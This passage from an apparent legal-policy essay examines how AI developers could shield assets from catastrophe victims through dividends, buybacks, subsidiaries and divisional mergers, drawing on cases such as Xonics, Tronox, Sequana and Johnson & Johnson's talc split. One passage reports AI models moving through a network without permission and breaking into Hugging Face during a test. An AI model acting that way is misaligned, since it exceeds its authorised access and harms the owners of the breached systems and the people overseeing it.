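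An October 2026 opinion article on Common Dreams argues that financial tools cannot deal with the worst AI risks. Insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe, so the article concludes that only rules that apply before a system is released will work. It calls for licences, independent testing and a legal power to stop dangerous projects.

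This argument is right about compensation for extinction, but it is much weaker for a disaster that kills a million people, because the survivors and the families of the dead would still need money. It also leaves out how the prospect of losing money can influence developers before anything goes wrong. The article's own proposal includes insurance and compensation funds as conditions of a licence.

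Financial penalties add little to a developer's incentive to avoid causing human extinction, since its owners would lose their lives and property whether or not it held a reserve. Penalties could still help indirectly if they made the developer fix a smaller failure with the same cause.

Van der Merwe and colleagues support both lawsuits and regulation, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they worry that the developers most willing to release a dangerous model will be the ones that most underestimate its risks. A company that wrongly thinks its model is safe has little fear of damages. It would also set aside too little if its reserve were based on its own risk estimate, whereas a safety rule would apply whatever the company believed.

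Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks earlier, and with less information, than a jury that has seen how a system failed. Regulators can require known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for better methods. A company can also follow safety rules without paying for the harm it still causes, so it may take on too many dangerous projects even if it carries out each one as the rules require (Shavell 1986).

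OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, even though the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had a great deal to lose from a serious accident. Their decision gives some support to the case for rules. A requirement to stop any test in which models moved through a network without permission could have ended this one 11 days before the main attack began.

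## Payments to shareholders while claims are still uncertain

The developer with $100 billion of assets could pay most of the money to its shareholders before any disaster, leaving much less for the victims. In the United States, company law restricts what directors may pay out, and voidable transfer law lets a court take back some payments later. Both depend on what the company owed when it paid, so applying either one requires estimating the value of claims that may never arise.

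A company can pay shareholders through dividends or by buying back its own shares. Shareholders give up shares only in a buyback, but both kinds of payment reduce the assets available to creditors, because a company cannot pay its debts with its own shares.

### What directors may pay out

The Delaware Code's *Dividends; payment; wasting asset corporations* (2026) lets directors pay dividends out of the company's surplus or, if it has none, out of its net profits for the current or previous financial year. Surplus is the company's assets minus its liabilities and its "capital", as the American Bankruptcy Institute explains. A company may not buy back shares if its capital is impaired.

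Capital is usually too small to give creditors much protection. A Delaware company that sells a billion shares at $83 each, with a par value of $0.0001, only has to treat $100,000 of the $83 billion as capital. The rest is surplus, and the directors can return it to shareholders the next day if nothing else prevents them.

Directors can also use current values instead of the figures in the accounts. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), Delaware's Supreme Court let a supermarket company buy back shares although its balance sheet showed that it owed more than it owned, because an outside valuation had put the business's worth above its book value. Anthropic's large accumulated deficit would therefore not rule out a dividend. In mid-2026, it could not have used the alternative of paying a dividend out of net profits, since it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half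 of the year, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

Directors who wilfully or negligently break these limits are liable for the full amount of the unlawful payment. The Delaware Code's *Liability of directors for unlawful payment of dividend or unlawful stock purchase* (2021) gives the company six years to recover it from them, and creditors can also do so if the company dissolves or becomes insolvent. A director who has to pay can recover money from shareholders who knew the facts that made the payment unlawful, but few investors in a listed company would know them.

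In practice, directors have a strong defence if they rely on the accounts. Chemours, a chemicals company that DuPont spun off in 2015, paid dividends and bought back shares while it faced large environmental liabilities. Its shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. According to the law firm Sidley, they argued that liabilities missing from the accounts had left Chemours insolvent or close to it. Another firm, Morris James, says the board had calculated the surplus available for these payments from ordinary US accounts presented by officers and experts. In 2021 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case under a provision that protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers or experts.

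This matters for a developer because US accounts record nothing for a disaster that has not happened. The directors of the developer in the running example could look at its accounts, find a surplus of almost $100 billion and pay it out. Their defence would be weaker if they knew the accounts omitted something important, such as a break-in the safety team had reported to the board that morning.

Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, which forbids a payment to shareholders if it would leave the company unable to pay its debts as they fall due, or with liabilities greater than its assets. Directors can again rely on reasonable accounts or a fair valuation. The test based on debts falling due is useful to suppliers and lenders, whose bills have due dates, but it does little for people who might be injured in an accident at some unknown time.

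English law keeps more money in the company. A company can pay dividends only from accumulated realised profits, which exclude the money investors paid for new shares, even the part above par value. Leaving aside the revaluation of its notes, Anthropic had accumulated losses of about $20 billion by June 2026. Under the English rule, it would have to earn that much or formally reduce its capital before paying a dividend. A public company needs a court's approval for a reduction, and creditors can object if the reduction puts their payment at risk. The rule would stop shareholders from taking back the money they put in, but the company could still spend all of it, for example on chips.

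### When a court can take a payment back

Voidable transfer law, called fraudulent transfer law in older statutes, began as a remedy against debtors who gave their property to relatives before creditors could collect. It now also covers many payments made without any dishonesty. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code is the federal version. State versions mostly follow one of two model laws, the Uniform Fraudulent Transfer Act and the newer Uniform Voidable Transactions Act (Willamette Insights, 2020). Creditors can use the state laws without a bankruptcy, and in a bankruptcy the trustee who represents them can use both state and federal law.

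Creditors can successfully challenge a payment to shareholders in two main ways. They can prove that the company made the payment in order to hinder, delay or defraud them, or they can show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for it and was in one of three kinds of financial trouble.

| Ground under the uniform state acts | Must the company have received too little in return? | Creditors it protects |
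|---|---|---|
| Intent to hinder, delay or defraud | No | Present and future |
| Unreasonably small assets for its business | Yes | Present and future |
| Debts beyond its ability to pay as they fell due | Yes | Present and future |
| Insolvency | Yes | Only those whose claims arose before the payment |

A dividend nearly always fails the test of equivalent value, because the company gets nothing for it. Creditors would normally say the same of a buyback. An AI company that buys shares from its staff might reply that the chance to sell keeps valuable researchers from leaving. But the company would have to show that this benefit was worth roughly what it paid and went beyond what the staff already owed in return for their salaries.

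The last row of the table creates a problem for victims of a future accident. If a developer pays a dividend in 2027 and its model injures someone in 2029, the victim must argue that her claim arose before the dividend to use the insolvency test under state law. She could argue that she already had a contingent claim because the developer had released the model by then. A trustee who uses section 548 avoids this problem because that section does not limit the insolvency test to existing creditors, but it covers a shorter period.

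### How a $1,000 billion debt becomes a $10 billion debt

A company is insolvent under the Bankruptcy Code if its debts exceed its property "at a fair valuation". The older uniform act uses almost the same words, according to Alston & Bird's *Valuing Contingent or Disputed Assets and Liabilities* (2014). Contingent debts count, but the courts had to decide how to value them.

American courts still follow the rule in *In the Matter of Xonics Photochemical, Inc* (Posner, 1988) that a court should value a contingent liability by multiplying the debt by the probability that the company will have to pay it. Xonics Photochemical was a small subsidiary with net assets of $1.7 million when its parent made it guarantee $28 million of another subsidiary's borrowing. Both sides in the case assumed that the guarantees, if valid, had made it insolvent at once. Posner, a federal appeals judge, called this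 absurd because every company that might be sued has a contingent liability, and counting such debts in full would make sound companies insolvent.

Posner's illustration was flawed because it applied the 1% chance of having to pay to the company's net assets instead of the full debt. He valued the guarantees at $17,000, reasoning that the company could not pay more than it had. Multiplying the full debt by 1% would have given $280,000.

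Easterbrook (1992), in *Covey v. Commercial National Bank of Peoria*, removed the cap that limited a contingent debt to the value of the company's assets. A construction company called Jobst had guaranteed its parent's debt of $7.4 million, and the bankruptcy judge found a 60% chance that it would have to pay. The guarantee therefore counted as $4.44 million, more than the $3.5 million Jobst was worth. The banks wanted to use 60% of $3.5 million, which would have left Jobst solvent. Easterbrook pointed out that a debt capped in this way can never exceed the company's assets, so no contingent debt could make a company insolvent. A court should instead treat a company as insolvent if a buyer with enough money to honour all its debts would take the whole company only if paid to.

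Such a buyer would subtract $10 billion from the developer's assets, because the developer has a 1% chance of owing $1,000 billion. The developer could then pay its shareholders up to $90 billion and still have assets equal to its debts. If the disaster then happened, victims would share $10 billion and recover one cent on the dollar, compared with ten cents if the developer had kept everything. The developer would also have less reason to be careful. Under Posner's capped version, it could pay out nearly all the money, because 1% of the remaining assets is always less than those assets.

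Easterbrook expected results like this. In the opinion, he mentions dangerous products, airliner crashes and nuclear meltdowns as remote events that could cost a company more than it owns, and concludes that it makes sense to treat companies facing such risks as solvent. That approach is sensible for deciding whether a construction company could afford to guarantee a loan, but it was never meant to make sure that a nuclear operator could pay for a meltdown.

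The developer could pay out $99 billion if the probability of the disaster is 0.1%, $80 billion if it is 2%, and nothing if it is 10%. A trustee would have to prove what the probability was on the date of the payment, probably with the disaster already in the news. Courts are unlikely to accept a rough estimate. In the Seventh Circuit's *Brandt, William A. v. Samuel Son & Company Limited, et al* (2008), an expert raised an aluminium company's debts from $206 million to $367 million by adding contingent liabilities, and the court rejected the evidence because such liabilities need discounting.

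Even the $10 billion might not count as a debt, because a debt requires a claim. If a court applied the test from *Piper Aircraft* to solvency, people who had no contact with the model before the payment would have no claim, and the developer could pay out the full $100 billion. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a broader "conduct" test, under which a claim exists once the company has done everything that gives rise to the liability, even if the harm appears later. Under that test, the developer's debt arises when it releases the model, so the $10 billion counts.

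The balance-sheet test is even looser for a successful developer, because its assets include the value of the business. Suppose Anthropic had the same 1% chance of owing $1 trillion. Counted as a $10 billion debt, this would hardly matter to a company that investors valued at more than $1 trillion in November, and Anthropic could pay out all its cash and remain solvent on paper. But a disaster would probably destroy most of that value on the day it created the debt, and the cash that could have compensated the victims would already have gone to shareholders.

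A high share price is also poor evidence that a company can meet catastrophic claims. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of cash and a 10% chance of owing $1,000 billion. Its expected debt is $100 billion, so a buyer who had to honour every debt would value it at minus $50 billion. Ordinary shareholders would lose only their shares if the claims arose, so they would pay up to $45 billion for the company, even though it is insolvent by Easterbrook's test.

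### Whether the small-capital test helps

A company can be solvent on paper and still have too little money for its business. The small-capital test covers this situation and, unlike the insolvency test, protects future creditors under state law. If the test required a company in a dangerous business to keep enough money to pay for its accidents, it could close much of the gap that *Xonics* leaves.

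Courts have mostly used the "unreasonably small capital" test to judge buyouts financed with debt. In *Moody v. Security Pacific* (1992), the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey asked whether the company's cash forecasts had been reasonable at the time of the deal. Forecasts must leave a margin for error and allow for difficulties that are likely to arise, such as a recession or higher interest rates. A 1% chance of catastrophe is not likely in that sense, so a court that followed *Moody* would probably ignore it.

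If a bolder judge held that $10 billion was unreasonably small for a business that could do $1,000 billion of harm, then by the same reasoning $100 billion would be too little, and the developer could not lawfully pay any dividend. Many airlines and chemical companies would have the same problem, because they could also cause an accident that costs more than they own. A judge could avoid this only by choosing a lower figure, and the statute gives no guidance on what it should be. A legislature could add a minimum to the statute. If it were $50 billion, for example, the developer could pay a dividend of at most $50 billion instead of $90 billion, but victims of the full disaster would still get only five cents on the dollar.

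The test is more useful against smaller, more frequent harms. A developer that knows from its own testing that its model will injure about 50 people a year has to allow for those injuries in its forecasts, as it does for salaries. The test would also stop a developer such as Anthropic from paying out all its cash to shareholders while nearly $70 billion of computing bills are due within a year. Victims would benefit from that money staying in the company, at least until it went to suppliers.

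### Estimates that turn out to be wrong

Companies with asbestos claims against them had to estimate their debts before paying shareholders, and several estimates proved much too low. In 2002 two American judges disagreed about whether a court reviewing such an estimate could use information that emerged later.

W.R. Grace, a chemicals company, separated its packaging business in 1998 and merged it with Sealed Air. Grace's shareholders received most of the shares in the merged company. Grace had estimated its asbestos liabilities at the time, but claims then rose sharply and it went bankrupt in 2001. Lawyers for the asbestos victims sued Sealed Air. Judge Alfred Wolin held that Grace's solvency in 1998 depended on what it actually owed then to people its products had already exposed, including those who claimed later, even if it had reasonably estimated less. Sealed Air settled just before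 the trial for $512.5 million in cash and nine million shares. By the time it paid in 2014, interest had raised the cash to about $930 million.

Babcock & Wilcox, a boiler maker, also reorganised in 1998. It cancelled a $313 million debt that its parent owed it and gave the parent its shares in several subsidiaries. It went bankrupt in 2000 because of its asbestos claims. Judge Jerry Brown decided that the company's estimate of those claims had been reasonable on the information available in 1998. He found that the company had been solvent at the time, and the parent kept what it had received.

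The disagreement matters most for latent harm. Suppose a developer's model corrupts hospital records in January and does $8 billion of damage. In March, before anyone knows about the damage, the developer pays a $6 billion dividend out of its $10 billion. Under Wolin's approach, the developer is then insolvent because it has $4 billion left and owes $8 billion, so a trustee can pursue the shareholders. Under Brown's approach, it is solvent if a competent estimate made in March would not have included the damage.

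Wolin's approach seems better for this case. The victims had already suffered the loss when the shareholders took the money, and under this approach a company gains nothing by failing to look for harm. But Brown's approach lets shareholders and lenders rely on a careful valuation. Under Wolin's, a shareholder who received an honest dividend might have to repay it years later because of an injury that no doctor or engineer could have detected when it was paid. A short look-back period limits that hardship, but it also protects the shareholders of companies whose victims fall ill slowly.

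Hindsight matters much less if the disaster has not begun by the time of the payment. When the developer with $100 billion makes its payment, no accident has happened, and the chance of one really is 1%. A disaster a year later would not prove that the chance had been 100%. Even a judge who agreed with Wolin could therefore value the debt at $10 billion and let the shareholders keep the $90 billion.

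### Payments intended to defeat a creditor

Creditors can avoid most of these calculations by proving that the company intended to put money out of their reach. They do not have to show that the company was insolvent, and the rule protects future creditors as well as present ones. Companies rarely state this intent, so courts infer it from circumstances such as a payment to insiders, a recent threat of a lawsuit or the transfer of nearly everything the company owns.

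Kerr-McGee was an energy and chemicals company that had polluted for decades. Between 2002 and 2006 it moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company, which kept the Kerr-McGee name. The old company became Tronox and was left with a chemicals business and the old environmental and injury claims. Anadarko, a larger oil company, bought the new Kerr-McGee a few months after the separation. Tronox went bankrupt in January 2009.

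In *Tronox v. Kerr-McGee* (2013), Judge Allan Gropper found that Kerr-McGee had intended to hinder and delay creditors, because the purpose of its plan was to free its best assets from the old claims. The separation had also left Tronox insolvent and short of capital. The defendants relied on the clean-up amounts recorded in Tronox's accounts, but Gropper did not accept these as a measure of what it owed, because under accounting rules companies record only losses that are probable and estimable. Directors who rely on the accounts may therefore escape personal liability, as they did at Chemours, while those who received the money have to return it. Gropper put the damages between $5.15 billion and $14.17 billion. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion in 2014, most of it for cleaning up polluted land.

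Claimants in an English case challenged a dividend both as a breach of directors' duties and through a claim based on intent, and the two claims had different results. AWA, a paper company, was liable for part of the cost of cleaning up the Fox River in Wisconsin. In May 2009 it paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. The dividend cancelled most of a larger debt that Sequana owed AWA, so no cash moved, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2022) explains. AWA's accounts had provided for the clean-up, but the cost far exceeded the estimate, according to South Square's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*. AWA entered insolvency proceedings in October 2018, more than nine years after the dividend.

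BTI 2014, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for ignoring creditors' interests. In *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant) v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022), the UK Supreme Court accepted that directors sometimes have to consider those interests before a company is insolvent. But in May 2009 AWA's insolvency was only a real risk, neither imminent nor probable, so the duty had not begun and the directors won. Delaware gives creditors even less protection, since they can sue over directors' duties only once the company is insolvent.

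The developer with a 1% chance of ruin is in much the same position as AWA. Its directors know that the risk is real but that ruin is improbable. Under *Sequana*, they could approve the $90 billion dividend without considering the victims.

Sequana still lost the other claim. The High Court had found that one purpose of the May dividend was to put assets beyond the reach of BAT, the tobacco group, which had a right to recover clean-up costs from AWA. It ordered Sequana to pay about $138 million. The Court of Appeal agreed with the finding about purpose in 2019. Section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court reverse such a transaction even if the company was solvent, and it protects people who might make a claim in the future. By the time of the Supreme Court's judgment, Sequana was in liquidation, so BAT had no guarantee of getting the money even though it had proved intent.

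A developer's warnings about catastrophe would not prove this kind of intent. Knowing that a payment might hurt future victims is different from making it for that purpose, and a company that pays a regular dividend can point to an ordinary reason for it. An email proposing to pay out the company's assets before it releases a dangerous model would be much better evidence, as would a sudden payout after a serious incident, particularly if the company had never made one before.

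### Late claims and the shield for securities payments

Section 548 reaches payments made within two years before a bankruptcy. The uniform state acts generally allow four years. For intentional transfers, they also allow one year after a creditor could reasonably have discovered the payment, if that is later. Gropper could reach the first steps of the Kerr-McGee plan, taken in 2002, because they were part of a single scheme that ended within the four years.

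These periods are short compared with the time the harms in question may take to occur. If the developer pays out $95 billion in January 2027, it keeps $5 billion against a debt that counts as $10 billion, so the payment makes it insolvent. A trustee can try to recover the whole $95 billion if the disaster and the bankruptcy come in 2028, but the shareholders keep it if both come in 2032. To avoid recovery, a developer would only have to pay its dividends early and stay in business for four years. AWA did this and stayed in business for longer than four years.

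Directors may still be liable for an earlier payment to shareholders after the company dissolves. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that no Delaware court has decided how much directors owe if they set aside too little for future claims during a dissolution. Even if their liability is capped, the firm thinks the cap would probably not apply to unlawful payments made before the dissolution.

Many shareholders who sold their shares are also protected by section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code. It stops a trustee from reversing certain payments made by or to banks, brokers and other financial institutions in connection with a securities contract. Congress wanted to keep one firm's failure from undoing trades across the market. The only exception is for intentional transfers under section 548, so a trustee cannot use the other three grounds in the table or the longer state look-back periods.

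Nearly every large share purchase passes through a bank, so the shield could have covered almost all of them. In *Merit Management v. FTI* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed it by holding that a bank acting as an intermediary does not count if the real payment was between two other parties. The next year, a federal appeals court in New York still applied the shield to protect the shareholders of Tribune, a newspaper company that had paid them more than $8 billion in a 2007 buyout and gone bankrupt in 2008. The court held that Tribune was itself a "financial institution" under the Code's definition, because it had been the customer of a trust company that acted as its agent in the buyout.

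A developer could arrange a buyback in the same way. If it bought $95 billion of its own shares through a trust company, a court that followed *Tribune* would let the sellers keep the money unless the trustee proved intent and the developer went bankrupt within two years. An ordinary dividend is harder to shield, since the shareholder sells nothing. Both kinds of payment do the same damage to victims, so the difference is hard to justify. Legislators who wanted to protect people injured by AI could deny the shield to a developer's payments to its own shareholders without disturbing trades between investors.

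### What AI developers have paid out so far

Frontier developers that sell only AI have raised far more from investors than they have returned. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", Kahawatungu reports. In 2025 it bought shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Each person could sell up to 20% of their holding, capped at $2 million, and the total came to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning another employee share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

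OpenAI has made the largest known buyback. In August 2026 it bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Employees had sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, but to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, so those sales took no money out of the company. The 2026 purchase used OpenAI's own funds and equaled about 4% of the roughly $180 billion the company had raised in total, a figure from *OpenAI-Aktie* on the German site finanzen.net.

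The buyback came weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but a court would have little reason to infer that the company was hiding money from claimants. OpenAI had arranged similar sales in each of the two previous years, and the payment was less than 1% of its valuation. The buyback would also pass the insolvency test, unless OpenAI's debts were far larger than public information suggests. Still, the $7 billion buyback was more than 20 times the insurance cover for emerging AI risks that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

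Based on the figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, existing shareholders initially sold almost $2 billion of shares in Anthropic's November offering. The buyers paid those shareholders directly, so the sales did not affect what victims could collect, and a limit on payouts should not cover such sales.

Both developers are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to hold money back. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Those people include possible accident victims. A board could cite the victims' interests as a reason to refuse a dividend, but the victims could not force it to refuse one, because Delaware lets only shareholders enforce the directors'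 balancing duty.

Developers are far more likely to spend their money than to give it to shareholders, and voidable transfer law generally doesn't let creditors recover money spent at a fair price. If a developer pays $90 billion for computing power at the market price, it has received equivalent value, so the supplier can keep the money. But if the developer uses that computing power to train a model that causes a disaster and can never be sold again, the victims are about as badly off as if the $90 billion had been paid as a dividend.

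A limit on payouts would therefore preserve little money now and cost developers little. That could change once a developer earns more than it can usefully invest. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares in 2024.

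## Moving assets or liabilities into subsidiaries

A developer can also put money beyond victims' reach without paying its shareholders anything, by moving assets or liabilities between companies in its group. Limited liability protects a parent company as it does any other shareholder, so what victims can collect depends on which company injured them and what that company owns.

### Three moves and what each one costs victims

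The simplest move is to put the dangerous work in a company with little money. Suppose the developer with $100 billion sets up a subsidiary with $1 billion and has it train and release the risky model. If the model does $1,000 billion of harm, the victims can collect $1 billion instead of $100 billion. The group's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $10 million, so halving the risk would save it only $5 million. A successful model would soon make the subsidiary rich, so the parent would have to keep taking the profits out as dividends or fees.

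A group can instead leave the risky company where it is and move its valuable assets elsewhere. If the developer gave $90 billion to a sister company for nothing, a court could treat the gift much like a dividend. A transfer of $90 billion to the developer's own subsidiary is harder to challenge, because the developer receives all the subsidiary's shares, which are worth $90 billion, and so has arguably received equivalent value. As long as the subsidiary has no debts, the victims lose little, because a bankruptcy trustee can sell the shares.

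But the subsidiary's own creditors collect from its assets first, and the shares are worth only what is left. Suppose the subsidiary later borrows $60 billion and loses it all on a failed data centre. It now has $90 billion in assets and owes $60 billion, so its shares are worth $30 billion. After a $1,000 billion disaster, the lenders get all their money back, and the victims collect $40 billion from the developer's remaining $10 billion and the value of the shares. If one company had held all the assets and debts, victims and lenders would have shared $100 billion in proportion to their claims, and the victims would have received about $94 billion. A court that reviewed the original transfer would find nothing wrong with the price, since the subsidiary owed nothing at the time.

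The third move separates old liabilities from the business. A company cannot normally transfer its debts without the creditors' consent. But it can leave the debts behind and move the business to a new company, as Kerr-McGee did with Tronox, or use a statute that lets one company divide into two. Suppose the developer assigns all liability for its released models to a new company and gives that company $10 billion. A 1% chance of owing $1,000 billion counts as a $10 billion debt, so the new company is just solvent on paper. The developer keeps $90 billion and continues building models. If the disaster happens, the victims get one cent on the dollar, as they would after a $90 billion dividend.

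Any of these moves could also defeat a duty to hold reserves that applied to each company separately. For example, a reserve based on the revenue of the company that released the model would be tiny if a sister company collected the subscription fees.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) describes the deal as a reverse triangular merger, after which xAI continued as a subsidiary of SpaceX.

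In a merger of this kind, the buyer creates a temporary company, which merges into the target and disappears. The target survives and keeps its own contracts and debts. Its shareholders receive shares in the buyer, which becomes its owner. NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. It also reports that the deal went through two intermediary companies in Nevada, let xAI's shareholders postpone tax and avoided any requirement to repay xAI's bondholders at once.

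The story also overstates the structure's effect when it reports that it protects SpaceX from any legal liability from xAI. A corporate lawyer quoted by NDTV says only that an acquired company's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" pass to the parent. SpaceX would still be liable for debts it guaranteed and for harm it caused itself. But the structure does protect SpaceX's other businesses. European authorities were investigating Grok at the time over sexualised fake images of real women and children. If people in those images win damages from xAI, they can collect from xAI but generally not from the rocket business or from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

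xAI's former shareholders did better, because they exchanged their shares for a stake in the whole group. In 2025 the segment that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A business with losses that large needs money from the rest of the group, and SpaceX could stop providing it after a disaster. The group had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March 2026. That figure combines every company in the group, so it does not show how much of the money someone injured by Grok could reach.

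xAI's debts still affected SpaceX after the merger. They put SpaceX in technical default on its own $1.5 billion credit line as soon as the deal closed, and its banks took a month to waive the default. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion, partly to repay loans and bonds of X and xAI. X.AI LLC, one of the xAI companies, guaranteed the new loan.

This refinancing helped Grok's victims by replacing debt, some of it secured and ranking ahead of them, with an unsecured loan. But it also hurt them, because SpaceX's lenders could now claim up to $20 billion from X.AI LLC, even for money SpaceX had spent on something else, while the victims had no matching claim on SpaceX. The guarantee was due to be temporary, since SpaceX had to put the proceeds of its planned share sale towards repaying the loan.

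Regulators may be able to act against more of a corporate group than private victims can. In December 2025, before the merger, the European Commission imposed a single fine of €120 million on X, its Irish subsidiary, xAI and Musk, who are challenging it. In April 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that it was unclear whether regulators could bar all of SpaceX from a market because of Grok, or only xAI. If they can bar all of SpaceX, it has a reason to supervise xAI that private lawsuits might not give it.

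### Chips and data centres that someone else owns

An xAI subsidiary rents computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board. Three leases require the subsidiary to pay about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor could insist on a guarantee before it handed over any equipment, but a person whom Grok injures has no chance to insist on one before the injury.

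Pau and Weinberg reported in The Information that SpaceX recorded a chip lease with Valor as $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025. This accounting treatment does not settle who owns the chips. A bankruptcy court might accept that Valor owns them, or it might treat the lease as a disguised loan secured by the chips. Either way, Valor would normally have first claim on the chips.

Anthropic's chip-financing deals work in a similar way, and Meta has used a separate company for an entire data centre. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion site in Louisiana into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it, and Meta owns the rest and rents the buildings from the venture.

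These arrangements probably reduce what victims can recover by less than their size suggests. If Anthropic or xAI had borrowed the money and bought the chips itself, the lender would have demanded security over the chips and would still have been paid before the victims. The greater danger to victims is that the claim for unpaid rent competes with theirs.

### James Hardie's foundation

James Hardie was once Australia's largest maker of asbestos products. Two subsidiaries had made most of these products, and during the 1990s the group moved much of their business and property out of them. In February 2001 it transferred the two subsidiaries to a new compensation foundation with net assets of A$293 million. The company announced that the foundation had enough money for all legitimate claims. Its actuaries' best estimate of the cost was A$286 million.

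Later that year the group moved its head company to the Netherlands. The old Australian parent kept a right to demand up to A$1.9 billion from the new Dutch parent, money that could have covered a shortfall. The group cancelled that right in March 2003.

By 2004 the estimated cost of the claims was about A$1.5 billion, roughly five times what the foundation had received. A public inquiry found that the money would run out within about three years. The victims had little legal claim on the rest of the group, but unions, customers and state governments pressured it heavily. James Hardie eventually agreed to pay a new fund up to 35% of its free cash flow each year for at least 40 years. In 2012 Australia's High Court upheld findings that seven former directors had breached their duties by approving the misleading announcement.

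The group had set money aside for people who had not yet claimed, as the wide rule would require, but the reserve still failed. The company that commissioned the estimate stood to gain from a low one, and it had no duty to add more money after the transfer. Its actuaries could not make a reliable estimate even with decades of asbestos claims to work from, so a single payment into a fund by an AI developer would be riskier still. The A$1.9 billion right was a better safeguard than the foundation's fixed sum, but it was worth little while the group could cancel it.

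### Johnson & Johnson's talc company

Texas law lets a company split itself into two or more companies and decide which of them gets each asset and liability. Lawyers call this a divisional merger. Under the statute, the split involves no "transfer," so the company can argue that voidable transfer law does not apply. The argument is weak in a federal bankruptcy because the Bankruptcy Code has its own broad definition of a transfer, but courts have not settled the point.

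In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson faced about 38,000 lawsuits from people who said its talcum powder had given them cancer. Its American consumer subsidiary converted from a New Jersey company to a Texas company, then split into two new companies. One received the business, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later, which halted the lawsuits.

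LTL also received a funding agreement in which Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company promised to pay LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, at least $61.5 billion. On paper, the talc claimants could still reach about as much money as before, but they lost the chance to put their cases to juries. Johnson & Johnson wanted one settlement in a bankruptcy court that would also cover people who fell ill later.

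The funding agreement made the split easier to defend, but it also led to the dismissal of LTL's first bankruptcy case. In January 2023 the federal appeals court for Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey ordered the dismissal because LTL could call on $61.5 billion and so was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, about two hours after the dismissal took effect. By then it had agreed to replace the funding agreement with a weaker one, backed mainly by a company worth about $30 billion, and Johnson & Johnson was offering $8.9 billion to settle. A judge dismissed the second case in July, again for lack of financial distress.

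Johnson & Johnson tried a third time in 2024, using another divisional merger to create Red River Talc. In March 2025 a Texas bankruptcy judge rejected its settlement plan of about $8 billion because of problems with the claimants' vote and because the plan protected companies that were not bankrupt. Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the lawsuits individually and said it would reverse about $7 billion it had accrued for the settlement.

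An AI developer could use the same statute. SpaceX is already a Texas corporation, and others could convert, as Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary did. A plan of division could assign a subsidiary all liability for models released before a certain date, including liability to people not yet injured. Those people would depend on the funding agreement that came with the split, which would protect them only if someone independent had to approve any change to it. LTL gave up its claim to $61.5 billion because the group that owed the money also controlled LTL.

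### When a parent has to pay

Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary by state. Usually the victim must show that the owner ignored the company's separate existence, for example by mixing the company's money with the owner's, and that shielding the owner from liability would be unjust or would reward something close to fraud. Courts also consider whether the company had too little capital, but that is rarely enough on its own.

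In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued William Carlton, a shareholder in the company that owned it. Carlton held shares in ten such companies, each with two cabs, and each cab had only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay just because the companies had few assets. The court reasoned that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

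If a law required an AI subsidiary to hold a $1 billion reserve, its parent could argue that the legislature had decided $1 billion was enough. Legislators could rule out this argument by stating that compliance is no defence to veil piercing.

In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American veil-piercing cases, law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The rate was 31% in tort cases and 42% in contract cases. This is surprising because a contract creditor could have asked for a guarantee and an accident victim could not. Some of the difference may come from which disputes reached a judgment, so the figures are not the odds for any particular victim.

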